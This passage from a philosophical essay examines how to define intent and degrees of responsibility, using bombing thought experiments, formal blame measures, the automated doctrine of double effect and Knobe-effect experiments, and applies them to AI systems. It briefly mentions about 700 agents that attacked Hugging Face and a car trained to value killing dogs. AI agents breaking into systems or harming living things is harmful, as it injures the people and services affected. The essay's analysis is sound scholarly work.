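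A standard that treats the destruction of an occupied plane as one outcome would imply that the fraudster directly intended it, by 81 to 80, but one that lists the explosion and the deaths separately would imply that he did not intend the deaths. The choice of list therefore needs a justification, and McMahan shows why that is hard to give. He imagines a woman whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. She knows that it will kill him, but McMahan finds it quite plausible that she could intend only to incapacitate him, a line of thought that goes back to Thomas Aquinas.

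If killing the attacker and incapacitating him are one outcome, the woman intends to kill. If they are two, it is hard to see why killing the civilians and making them seem dead should be one. Treating the bomber's outcomes as two and calling the killing a means of making the civilians seem dead raises the same difficulty, because we could equally say that the woman kills her attacker as a means of stopping him. A standard that combined the outcomes for the bomber but separated them for the woman would probably reflect our opinion of who did wrong. Legislators may write such a standard, but they could not then cite the difference in intent as the reason for condemning only the bomber.

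A mechanical rule would avoid this bias. Ashton proposes grouping events that have the same causes and utilities of the same sign. In Ashton's example, an owner has two insurance policies and would like both to pay but would be satisfied with either. As with Louis's two victims, asking about each payment separately wrongly implies that the owner intends neither. Grouping the payments makes them one outcome, which the owner intends.

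In the original plane case, the rule keeps the payment and the deaths separate because the fraudster values the payment at 100 and the deaths at −20. If he instead gains a small amount d from the deaths, the rule combines them with the payment. Bombing is then worth 100 + d, and shopping with the combined outcome guaranteed is worth 101 + d, so he intends the deaths however small d is. Without grouping, d had to be more than 1, the value of his shopping trip. The rule is an improvement because his leisure plans no longer matter. However, it treats a fraudster who is very slightly pleased by the deaths as intending to kill, but not one who is completely indifferent. It also doesn't change the result for Bennett's bomber, whose two variables stay separate because he regrets the permanent loss of life.

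### Counting harms that are nearly certain given the means

Foot considers the idea that anything very close to what we aim at should count as part of the aim. The simplest way to make "close" precise is to use probability. A harm would count as intended if it were nearly certain given the action and one of the agent's intended means. This resembles Ashton's success test for indirect intent.

In the plane case, the deaths therefore count even if the bomb is unreliable. The result also depends less on how the modeller divides up events, because the deaths are certain given either "explosion" or "plane destroyed with everyone aboard".

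The test also implies that the strategic bomber intends to kill the civilians who live next to the factory, since their deaths are certain if he destroys it, and that the surgeon who performs the hysterectomy intends the death of the foetus. Philosophers appealed to closeness to condemn the terror bomber without condemning these two, so this version fails to do what it was meant to do. Someone who already thinks that near-certain side effects are intended can accept the result, but doesn't need closeness to reach it.

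The test is sometimes too narrow as well. Suppose the terror bomber thinks there is a 30% chance that the civilians will be in deep shelters, where they will survive but seem dead. Given that they seem dead, the probability that they are dead is only 0.7. With a threshold of 0.95, he does not count as intending to kill them, even though he is bombing them.

Closeness could instead be conceptual, so that a harm counts as intended if it is part of the concept of the means. This works for the fat man, because a person in small pieces is by definition dead. It fails for the terror bomber, because people can seem dead without being dead, and for the plane, which could explode after everyone aboard had parachuted out.

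### Asking whether the agent involves the victims

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gives up trying to show that the agent intended the harm. His version of the doctrine, which Fischer and colleagues quote at length, distinguishes direct from indirect agency. Agency is direct if the agent deliberately involved the victims in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement, and harm came to them at least partly as a result. It is indirect if the agent intended no such involvement or if the involvement did not contribute to the harm.

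This avoids the argument about fine descriptions. The terror bomber may need the civilians only to seem dead, but he clearly intends his bombs to hit them. The surgeon intends to do something to the child's head, and the cavers intend to do something to the man. Quinn treats such cases differently because the agent presumes that other people are available for his purposes. Quinn thinks direct agency can be permissible, but that it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, provided that the action violates someone's rights in any case.

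In the plane case, the fraudster has no use for the passengers, since he would get the same money for an empty plane. His agency is therefore indirect, like the strategic bomber's, while the assassin's is direct. Quinn's view also handles a variation that the guarantee test does not. Suppose the insurer would be suspicious of an explosion on an empty plane, so the fraudster waits for a full one. If the passengers' presence and their deaths are separate variables, he intends their presence but still not their deaths. On Quinn's account his agency is now direct because he is using the passengers as cover, which seems right.

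Classifying the original fraudster's agency as indirect does not make him innocent. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous with gravediggers who give away the same oil to get orders for graves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but she says both groups would count as murderers in both law and morality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Quinn's question covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, since he deliberately involves himself in the explosion. It also covers killing in self-defence with overwhelming force. If these acts are permissible, supporters of the doctrine can no longer explain why by calling the deaths side effects.

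Fischer and colleagues go further and argue that the problem of closeness recurs in Quinn's definition. In one of their examples, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers racing nearby will kill Sam, and they do. Because Jack involves Sam in his plan and Sam dies as a result, Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency. But Jack needs Sam only to leave, and his attitude to the death is like the strategic bomber's.

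Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence served Jack's purpose, but the drive killed Sam, so Jack's agency would be indirect. But the terror bomber's purpose required only that the civilians seem dead, and the harm came from their actually dying. His agency would be indirect too, and Bennett's argument would succeed after all. To classify Jack and the bomber differently, Quinn would have to say how closely the harm must be linked to the useful part of the involvement, which is the question he hoped to avoid.

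In another example from Fischer and colleagues, a bomb is in a box next to some valuable books. If we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry the box away and the bomb kills her, our agency is direct. Suppose instead that we ask her to put the books in a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb will kill her while she is near it. She forgets the instruction, carries the bomb away and dies. Our agency is now indirect because of her mistake, since she never did what we intended and so it did not contribute to her death. Judging the plan instead of the events would fix this, but Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn defines indirect agency by what actually contributed to the harm.

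McMahan, who regards his paper as a friendly revision, concentrates on the condition about rights. Two nephews each ask a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, and lightning kills both uncles. One nephew was worried about his car and ignored a one-in-a-million risk. The other hoped his uncle would die so that he would inherit. Both nephews are guilty of harmful direct agency if the condition is dropped, and neither is if it is kept, because asking someone to close a car window does not violate his rights. Either way, the nephews get the same verdict despite their different aims, so Quinn's question cannot fully replace the question about intent.

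### A network with no agreed list of variables

In all these examples, the analyst can start from ordinary words such as "explosion" and "death". A trained network computes with numbers, and there is no agreement on which of its internal patterns, if any, represent explosions or deaths. Two investigators with different lists of outcomes could apply the guarantee test to the same program and reach opposite conclusions about whether it intended to kill.

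The CoinRun experiments show how this can happen. Until the experimenters moved the coin, an observer could have treated "get the coin" and "reach the end" as one outcome. They could move it because they controlled the game. Experimenters can't easily make people seem dead until a war ends and then recover, though they could simulate this.

Evidence from inside a network could help show which distinctions the network makes. Suppose investigators find one pattern of activity in the fraudster's program that rises with the number of deaths it predicts, and another that rises when it predicts an explosion. They then alter the first pattern. If the program now predicts that the passengers will survive, but still predicts that the plane will explode and the insurer will pay, it represents the two outcomes separately. If it also still plants the bomb, its forecast of the deaths was probably not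 a reason for its decision. The experiment would also provide evidence that the program foresaw the deaths.

Finding no separate patterns would be harder to interpret. The program might treat the destruction of a full plane as one event, or the investigators might have looked in the wrong place. A network could also combine the two outcomes at one stage of processing and separate them at another, and the separate versions might not affect the decision. Investigators might also mislabel a pattern as "deaths" when it responds to large explosions near people, and they couldn't tell the difference until they tested an explosion that everybody survived.

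Even a court that knew everything about the network would still have to choose between the network's variables and its own. If it used the network's, a crude program that could not distinguish the explosion from the deaths would count as intending to kill, while a more sophisticated program that planted the same bombs would not. A developer could then reduce a system's apparent intent by training it to make finer distinctions, without preventing any deaths. If the court instead used a public list of variables, evidence from inside the network would still help to show what the program foresaw, but it would not affect how the outcome should be described.

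An investigator can at least settle the list of variables before running the tests, then check whether a different list changes the verdict. The verdict on the assassin's program is the same whether the variables are separate or combined, because guaranteeing the outcome that includes the deaths is enough to stop it from bombing in either case. Dividing the deaths into periods does not change the verdict either, because the program's goal requires the passengers to stay dead. For the fraudster's program, combining the explosion with the deaths does change the verdict, so a claim that it directly intended to kill needs a separate argument for treating them as one outcome.

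## Whether intent changes the degree of responsibility

Suppose a court treats the explosion and the deaths as separate outcomes and concludes that the fraudster did not directly intend to kill anyone. It still has to decide whether he is less responsible for the deaths than the assassin. Two formal measures of responsibility give both men the same score, because neither depends on what an agent was trying to do. The doctrine of double effect, by contrast, makes intent part of the test for whether an action is permissible.

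### Blame as a rise in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an agent's degree of blameworthiness for a bad outcome by comparing its action a with an alternative a′. They first calculate how much more likely a made the outcome:

δ = P(outcome, if the agent does a) − P(outcome, if the agent does a′)

If the result is negative, δ is 0. They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

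Blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The modeller chooses N, which must exceed the cost of every available action. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest score across the alternatives.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died, so δ is 1. If we set the cost of Bob's life at 1,000 and N at 1,050, his blameworthiness is 50/1,050, or about 0.05. If N is a million, it is 0.999. We do not usually blame people like Bob, which is a reason to choose the smaller N, but the formula does not require it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N should depend on the situation and that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective.

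Suppose that neither bombing nor shopping is costly in itself for the owners of the plane. The fraudster and the assassin then both score 1 for the deaths if the bomb is reliable, and 0.015 if it is Ashton's bomb, which has a 1.5% chance of working.

The low score for the unreliable bomb is hard to accept. The owner who takes the same risk by skipping an engine repair also scores 0.015, or 0.0135 if the repair would have cost him 10 and N is 100. The measure therefore gives nearly the same score to a man trying to blow up an occupied plane as to one trying to save money on maintenance.

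The degree of responsibility also depends on how cost is defined. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only variables that an action can make worse for the agent, so the insurance money the fraudster would forgo by staying at home is not a cost. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, adapted the measure for a system that learns models of moral situations from data. They define the cost of an action as minus the expected utility of its outcomes. Bombing then has a cost of −80 and shopping a cost of −1, a difference of 79. With N at 200, both owners' scores fall from 1 to about 0.6, only because they had so much to gain from the crime. The original measure excludes that gain, so the two cost functions cannot be equivalent here, although Hammond and Belle regard them as equivalent.

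A high score does not mean that the agent acted wrongly. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one scores 1 for the single death, and would also have scored 1 for the five deaths by doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that others might call this person responsible rather than blameworthy.

They leave the score and intent as separate components of moral responsibility because they think it is unclear how to combine them. They say the psychologist Bernard Weiner's term "responsibility" corresponds roughly to their score, while his term "blame" corresponds to the score together with intention.

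Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, however, require intent for praise. An agent gets no praise for a good outcome it did not intend, however likely its action made that outcome. If the fraudster foresees that the crash will bring work to a salvage company, he gets no credit for the jobs, although he gets full blame for the deaths. They set no such condition for blame, because we may well blame people for outcomes they did not intend.

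### A harm that would have happened anyway

A person can intend a death and still have a blameworthiness of 0 for it. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, another man, Black, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones is certain of this, Smith's death has a probability of 1 whatever Jones does, so his blameworthiness is 0. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that Black would succeed, his blameworthiness is 0.3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find these results reasonable and note that nobody can be certain such a scheme would work.

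That defence is weaker when many agents act together. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes a firing squad of ten highly trained soldiers, each of whom is sure that the others will fire. No soldier thinks he can change the probability of the prisoner's death, so none is to blame for it. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would escape blame in the same way if each could be sure that the rest would break in without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise this difficulty in an example about overfishing, where each fisherman's degree of blame is close to 0 but the group's is close to 1. They leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

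Beckers instead makes an agent responsible for an outcome if it meets two conditions:

- Causal condition: its action actually caused the outcome.
- Epistemic condition: by its own estimates, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

The agent must also have had control over its action, a condition Beckers assumes an AI system meets whenever its program runs correctly.

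The second part of the epistemic condition covers the firing squad. A soldier cannot save the prisoner by holding his fire, but he can avoid being one of the people who kill him, so he is responsible if he fires.

Beckers builds the causal condition on an older definition, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of facts sufficient for the outcome. If two assassins' bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment, both shots are causes, because each was sufficient for his death even though neither was necessary. But suppose a fast assassin holds his fire and a slower one kills the victim. Under the older definition, holding fire is also a cause of the death, because it left the victim alive for the slower assassin to shoot. Beckers excludes this absurd result by requiring that some alternative available to the agent would not have led to the outcome along the same causal path or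 part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim along part of the same path, so holding fire is not a cause.

The account differs in both conditions from that of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and from the one the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees published in 2012. Braham and van Hees also require the agent to have intended its action, but not the harm. As Beckers restates their view, an agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome and it failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Their definition of causation covers only direct causes, so it has trouble when two assassins shoot and the victim, hit by the first bullet, falls out of the way of the second.

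Beckers disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about causation and uses another shooting to show why. Ann loads Ben's gun, Ben decides not to shoot, and Carl shoots the prisoner only because Ben did not. Under Halpern's definition, Ann's loading the gun is part of a cause of the death. Beckers rejects this because nobody fired the gun she loaded.

### A bomb with two switches

The epistemic conditions come apart in another of Beckers's examples. Two assassins control one bomb, each with a switch. Three detonators can set it off:

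- Detonator 1 works if only the first switch is on.
- Detonator 2 works if only the second switch is on.
- Detonator 3 works whenever the first switch is on.

The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. He turns on his own switch, which guarantees an explosion. The first assassin leaves his switch off, so detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

| What the second assassin expects | If he turns his switch on | If he leaves it off |
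|---|---|---|
| Probability of an explosion | 1 | 0.6 |
| Probability that his choice causes it | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The second row is surprising. If both switches are on, detonator 3 is the only one that works, and it doesn't depend on the second switch. Turning on the second switch therefore causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If only the first switch is on, detonators 1 and 3 both work. Detonator 1 works only if the second switch is off, so leaving that switch off counts as a cause of the explosion, with a probability of 0.6.

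By turning on his switch, the second assassin minimised his chance of causing the explosion, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. But he is responsible under Beckers's condition, because he raised the probability of the explosion from 0.6 to 1. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.4 if the cost of using the switch is set to zero.

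| Case | Braham and van Hees | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin who turns on the second switch | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Soldier certain that the rest of the squad will fire | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define only the components of responsibility, so Beckers had to construct the definition in the middle column. The examples support comparing the probability of the harm first, and the probability of causing it only if there is a tie.

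Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It compares the action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, using the probability of causing the outcome to choose between equally good alternatives:

Degree = rise in P(outcome) + α × rise in P(causing the outcome)

α weights the second term, which counts as 0 if negative. The assassin with the switch scores 0.4, and each soldier scores α. Each plane owner scores 1 + α with a reliable bomb and 0.015 × (1 + α) with Ashton's bomb.

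Two people with the same aim can have very different scores. Suppose two assassins are trying to kill the same man. One shoots 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and on this occasion both shoot. The reliable assassin thought the victim would probably survive without his shot, so he scores 0.95 + α. His hesitant partner thought the victim would probably die anyway, so he scores 0.05 + α.

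The choice of variables can also matter, as in the case of the assassin whose accomplice will certainly bomb the plane if he does not. In a model where the deaths depend directly on the two men's decisions, he scores α, like a soldier in the squad. If the model adds a variable for each bomb's explosion, going shopping instead also counts as a cause of the deaths, because it sets off the accomplice's bomb along a separate path. The assassin then cannot make himself less likely to be a cause, so he is not responsible at all.

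Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame, which would also depend on harm and benefit, and possibly on intention. Beckers leaves blame for later work, so the account cannot yet distinguish the fraudster from the assassin.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect has included intent from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he does not intend the death. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions that must all hold for an action with both a good and a bad effect to be permissible. The table shows how they apply to the two wartime bombers and the fraudster. It leaves out the argument that a terror bomber needs his victims only to seem dead.

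| Condition | Strategic bomber | Terror bomber | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is good or at least neutral in itself | Met, if bombing in this war can be | Met, if bombing in this war can be | Not met, because the act is a fraud |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | Met | Not met | He does not intend the deaths |
| The bad effect does not produce the good one | Met | Not met | The deaths do not produce the payment |
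| There is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect | Depends on the factory's importance | Cannot rescue the raid | Not met |

The doctrine condemns the fraudster even though he neither aimed at the deaths nor used them, because an insurance payment is not a serious enough reason to let a planeload of people die. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against thinking that a harm is permissible just because it is a side effect. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain.

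Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimise the harm it foresees. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. This condition distinguishes a fraudster who would pay to have the plane emptied first from one who would not.

In the traditional Catholic version of the doctrine of double effect, no benefit can justify killing an innocent person as a means. Quinn's version is less strict. If, for example, the deaths of people whom the agent uses counted three times as much as other deaths, saving 150 lives might justify a raid that killed 100 civilians as a side effect, while a terror raid that killed 100 would have to save more than 300.

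### Checking the conditions by computer

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into logical conditions that a program can check. An action passes if:

1. It is not forbidden.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a chosen positive threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effects.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

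The informal version also requires that the agent would rather not face the choice at all. The formal version omits this condition because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

To test whether a bad effect is a means, the program removes all its information about the people and objects involved in that effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two cases in which a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. Switching would still save the two if he were not there, so his death is a side effect. In the other, the agent can push a third person in front of the trolley. Without him, nothing would stop the trolley, so his death is a means. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the fourth condition.

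On this test, the plane passengers' deaths are a side effect, because an empty plane would earn the fraudster the same payment. The deaths of the terror bomber's civilian victims count as a means, even if he says that he needs them only to seem dead, because nobody could seem dead if there were no civilians.

But the test gives the wrong answer about Foot's cavers. If we remove the fat man from the story, nothing blocks the exit and the cavers escape, so the test counts his death as a side effect of blasting him out of the way. It detects victims who are useful to the agent, but not victims who are obstacles. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect.

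They cannot handle uncertainty, so they cannot represent Ashton's unreliable bomb. Someone also has to tell the program what the agent intends. In the trolley simulations, the program derives an intention to save the two people from a rule stating that the agent ought to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that no one can verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, because the checker needs to know at least the system's intentions and which actions are forbidden.

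The argument for requiring intentions compares two self-driving cars with the same utilities and options. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first car's action satisfies the doctrine, even though both cars do the same thing.

### Judging the act and judging the agent

But if the second car is not permitted to hit the dog, its only other option is to hit the human, which is surely worse. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, and Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, would avoid this result by holding that intent does not determine whether an action is permissible. According to Holton, their criticism starts from the idea that someone deciding what is permissible should consider the action rather than their own state of mind. A pilot deciding whether to bomb a factory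 should ask how much the factory matters to the war and how many people will die. If he notices that he is looking forward to the deaths, that is a fact about him, and cancelling the raid for that reason would leave the enemy with its factory.

Scanlon raises two further objections in *Intention and Permissibility*. He knows of no satisfying theory of why the difference between intended and foreseen consequences should matter morally. He also thinks it is permissible to divert the trolley in the loop case, even though the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. This second view is compatible with the finding that people judge the loop case less permissible than the ordinary case, since one action can be less permissible than another without being forbidden.

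Critics still have to explain why terror bombing seems wrong when a raid on a factory may not be. In an exchange with Dancy, Scanlon suggests that in cases like terror bombing, the benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. He thinks people mistake this for a point about intention because they use moral principles in two ways. A person can use a principle to decide what to do, and others can later use the same principle to assess how he made the decision. His intentions matter to that assessment. Scanlon leaves open whether intentions affect permissibility in other cases.

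Scanlon's explanation is incomplete if the two raids would shorten the war by the same amount and kill the same number of people. The remaining difference is that the terror raid shortens the war through the civilians' deaths. Scanlon could say that a benefit achieved this way cannot justify killing. That would concede part of the doctrine of double effect, but not the part about the pilot's intentions, because the pilot can consider whether the deaths produce the benefit without examining his own intentions. The objection therefore counts against Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's third condition, which concerns what the agent intends, but not against their fourth, which concerns whether the harm is a means to the benefit.

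A fairer test would vary only the agent's intent. Moschella reports that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff sees no difference in permissibility between such cases. If two pilots bomb the same factory in the same way, but one secretly wants the civilians dead, it is hard to see why only that pilot's raid should be forbidden.

One reply is that the second pilot would want to go back if the bombs destroyed the factory but the civilians survived, which would reveal his intention. Thomson and Scanlon can answer that the second raid would be a separate, wrong action. Their answer is less useful for someone choosing a whole policy, such as a company deciding whether to sell the car that places a positive value on killing dogs. The company has good reason to reject that car, even if hitting the dog was the car's best option in the emergency.

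In her argument about a doctor who might end a patient's life, Thomson infers that if we may encourage someone to do something regardless of his intent, he may do it regardless of his intent. Walen says this does not follow. We might rightly urge the bloodthirsty pilot to destroy the factory, because doing so would save many lives, and still think he acts wrongly if he does it for the sake of the deaths. This shows a gap in Thomson's argument, but a defender of double effect would still have to show that the pilot acts wrongly, not merely that he has a bad motive.

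Holton appeals to moral resolutions, which people form because war or provocation may later corrupt their judgement. Someone might resolve never to torture anyone, knowing that torture could seem justified after a terrorist attack. A pilot could similarly resolve never to aim at civilian deaths. The risk of corrupted judgement is a good reason to adopt a rule about one's aims, but it does not show that every action that breaks the rule is wrong because of its aim.

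The plane owners' actions are impermissible on every view in this debate. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a court can condemn both bombings without asking about intent, then consider intent when it decides how badly each man behaved.

### Three weights for indirect intent

To include this judgement in a single score, the court could multiply an agent's degree of blameworthiness by 1 if he directly intended the harm and by 0.5 if he did not intend it in any sense. These weights are arbitrary, but they allow a comparison of three treatments of indirect intent. The court could give it a weight of 1, the same as direct intent, an intermediate weight of 0.75, or a weight of 0.5, the same as no intent.

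| Owner who bombs a full plane | Blameworthiness | Same weight | Intermediate weight | No extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraudster who minds the deaths | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Fraudster who is indifferent to them | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Owner who is sure that the plane is empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving indirect intent the same weight as direct intent fits Sidgwick's view that people choose the results they foresee. Giving it an intermediate weight resembles the *Model Penal Code*, which ranks knowledge below purpose in culpability. Quinn's version of double effect supports giving direct intent more weight than indirect intent, but it does not settle whether indirect intent should add to responsibility at all.

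The argument for no extra weight is that the degree of blameworthiness already depends on how likely the harm was and how easily the agent could have avoided it. Counting near-certainty again makes the score jump at the threshold for indirect intent. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. An agent whose action has a 94% chance of killing someone scores 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47. At 96%, the agent scores 0.96 if indirect intent has the same weight as direct intent, 0.72 with the intermediate weight and 0.48 with no extra weight. Only with no extra weight does the score rise in proportion to the risk.

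This argument depends on whose probabilities the court uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes replace the agent's own probabilities with those he should have had. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning that a drug could kill his patient. Under this approach, an owner who carelessly assumes that his plane is empty has a blameworthiness of 1 and a final score of 0.5. With no extra weight for indirect intent, the fraudster gets the same score, although only he knew that people would die. A court could distinguish the two by calculating the score twice, once with the agent's own beliefs and once with the beliefs he should have had.

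None of the three weights distinguishes the fraudster who minds the deaths from the indifferent one. That seems right for this bombing, since the passengers gain nothing from his regret. Even an owner who valued their deaths at −98 would plant the bomb, because it would be worth 2 to him and shopping only 1. But the two men would act differently if the insurance paid only 15. Bombing would then be worth −5 to the man who values the deaths at −20, so he would go shopping and score 0 for the deaths. The indifferent man would still plant the bomb and score 1 before any weighting. The measure therefore reflects his indifference when it leads him to cause a harm that the other man would avoid.

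The unreliable bomb case is the best reason to give indirect intent some weight of its own. Multiplying barely helps, because even the assassin scores only 0.015. A court could instead add a fixed amount for direct intent, such as 0.5, which would give the assassin 0.515. That addition would also give Jones 0.5 for poisoning Smith when Black was certain to succeed.

The court would then have to decide how much to add to the score of the fraudster with the same bomb. If it added nothing, he would score 0.015, the same as the owner who skipped the engine repair. Both men foresaw the same risk and could have avoided it, so those factors cannot explain why the fraudster seems worse. Ashton's success test separates them, since only the fraudster passes it.

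## How people judge foreseen harm by humans and by machines

Jurors trying the fraudster would have to decide whether he intended the deaths, and they would probably rely partly on the everyday meaning of "intend". Psychologists have studied how people use the word by giving them short stories in which someone foresees a side effect and does not care about it.

### The chairman who does not care

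Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and he doesn't care about that either.

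Knobe gave 42 people a military version. A lieutenant sends his squad to capture a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. The order moves them either into enemy fire, which kills some of them, or out of it, which saves them.

| Story | Side effect | Readers who called it intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Harms the environment | 82% |
| Chairman | Helps the environment | 23% |
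| Lieutenant | Puts the soldiers in the line of fire | 77% |
| Lieutenant | Takes the soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% |

Neither of the main views of intent predicts this pattern. The chairman expects the side effect in both stories, but it is neither his end nor his means, so he intends it in neither story on the narrow view and in both on the broad view. The published figures fit two groups of 39 readers, with 32 in one group calling the harm intentional and nine in the other calling the help intentional. The narrow view therefore matches 37 of the 78 answers and the broad view 41, so neither does much better than chance. A definition that counts near-certain side effects as intended only when they are harmful matches 62.

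Criminal lawyers effectively use this last definition, but it requires someone to judge which effects are harmful. The chairman is as confident of the effect and as indifferent to it in one story as in the other, so a definition based only on how likely he thought the effect was and how much he wanted it must give the same result in both.

Knobe also asked readers how much blame or praise the two men deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame for the harms averaged 4.8 and praise for the benefits 1.4. Readers who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might explain why people use "intentionally" differently in the two cases. The correlation does not establish this. Readers may have blamed the chairman more because they thought he had harmed the environment intentionally.

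### Replications and rival explanations

Later experiments mostly support the result. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two successful attempts. In one, the 2018 project Many Labs 2, the standardised effect size was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications across several kinds of story and different cultures and ages.

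An Iranian experiment is an exception. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect") tested 416 university students on eight stories about harm and eight about help, with 26 students per story, and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. The experiment used a variety of scenarios, so the stories as well as the country could explain the difference. *Valence of agents and recipients moderates the side-effect effect*, by Stewart, Kennedy and Haigh, reports two experiments in which the effect depended not only on the outcome but also on whether the person acting and the people affected were good or bad.

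The pattern has several explanations. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people talk this way but, as Knobe reports in a reply, question what this shows. A reader might think that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but avoid saying so because it sounds like an excuse. Knobe's question also gave readers no way to say that the chairman had acted knowingly but not intentionally. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) uses six studies to dispute the claim that blame distorts these judgements.

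The philosopher Frank Hindriks explains the difference by how the agent sees the side effect. On his account, which Cova describes and criticises in *New experimental challenges to Hindriks*, a side effect counts as intentional only if the agent saw it as a normative reason, meaning a consideration that bears on what he ought to do. On this view, the chairman who harms the environment ignores something he knows counts against his plan. Yale Scientific reports a later explanation from Knobe, that people compare the chairman's attitude with what they would expect of him. The same indifference makes him seem shockingly willing to do harm in one story and shockingly unwilling to help in the other.

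These explanations would lead to different definitions of intent for software. If Hindriks is right, the definition could include whether a program treats a side effect as a reason against its plan, and would still depend only on the program. If people are comparing the agent with a decent person, the definition needs a public standard of decency. If they are only avoiding saying something that sounds like an excuse, the definition may not need to change.

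### What ordinary usage can settle

Experiments like Knobe's test whether a definition matches the way people use a word. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew the claim after reading an early version of Knobe's paper. Knobe warns, however, that ordinary language is not the final authority, so side effects might be unintentional even if most people call them intentional.

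If people call the fraudster's killing intentional because they already blame him for it, their answers cannot also justify the blame. Legislators may also have good reasons to depart from ordinary usage, as the *Model Penal Code* does in defining "intentionally" as "purposely".

The experiments would still help those legislators predict what juries may do. If four in five people naturally call a foreseen harm intentional, some jurors may convict an insurance bomber of an offence that requires purpose, even after a judge has explained the difference between purpose and foresight. Researchers would need a separate experiment to measure how much the judge's explanation changes people's answers. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found only partial agreement between 32 models and human judgements of responsibility and blame, so developers may not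 be able to replace such surveys with a language model's answers.

### Inferring an aim from a choice of track

Beliefs about intent also influence moral judgement. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that when an action has both good and bad effects, people's moral judgements can change dramatically depending on which effects the agent intended. In the usual example, a pair of trolley cases, people judge it less permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track that loops back than onto an ordinary one, although one man dies and five are saved in both cases.

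*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how an observer could infer an agent's intentions from its choice. The observer starts with probabilities for what the agent might want. After seeing the choice, the observer updates them by Bayes' rule, based on how likely each set of desires made that choice. Under the paper's definition of intent, the agent intended the outcomes on which its choice depended.

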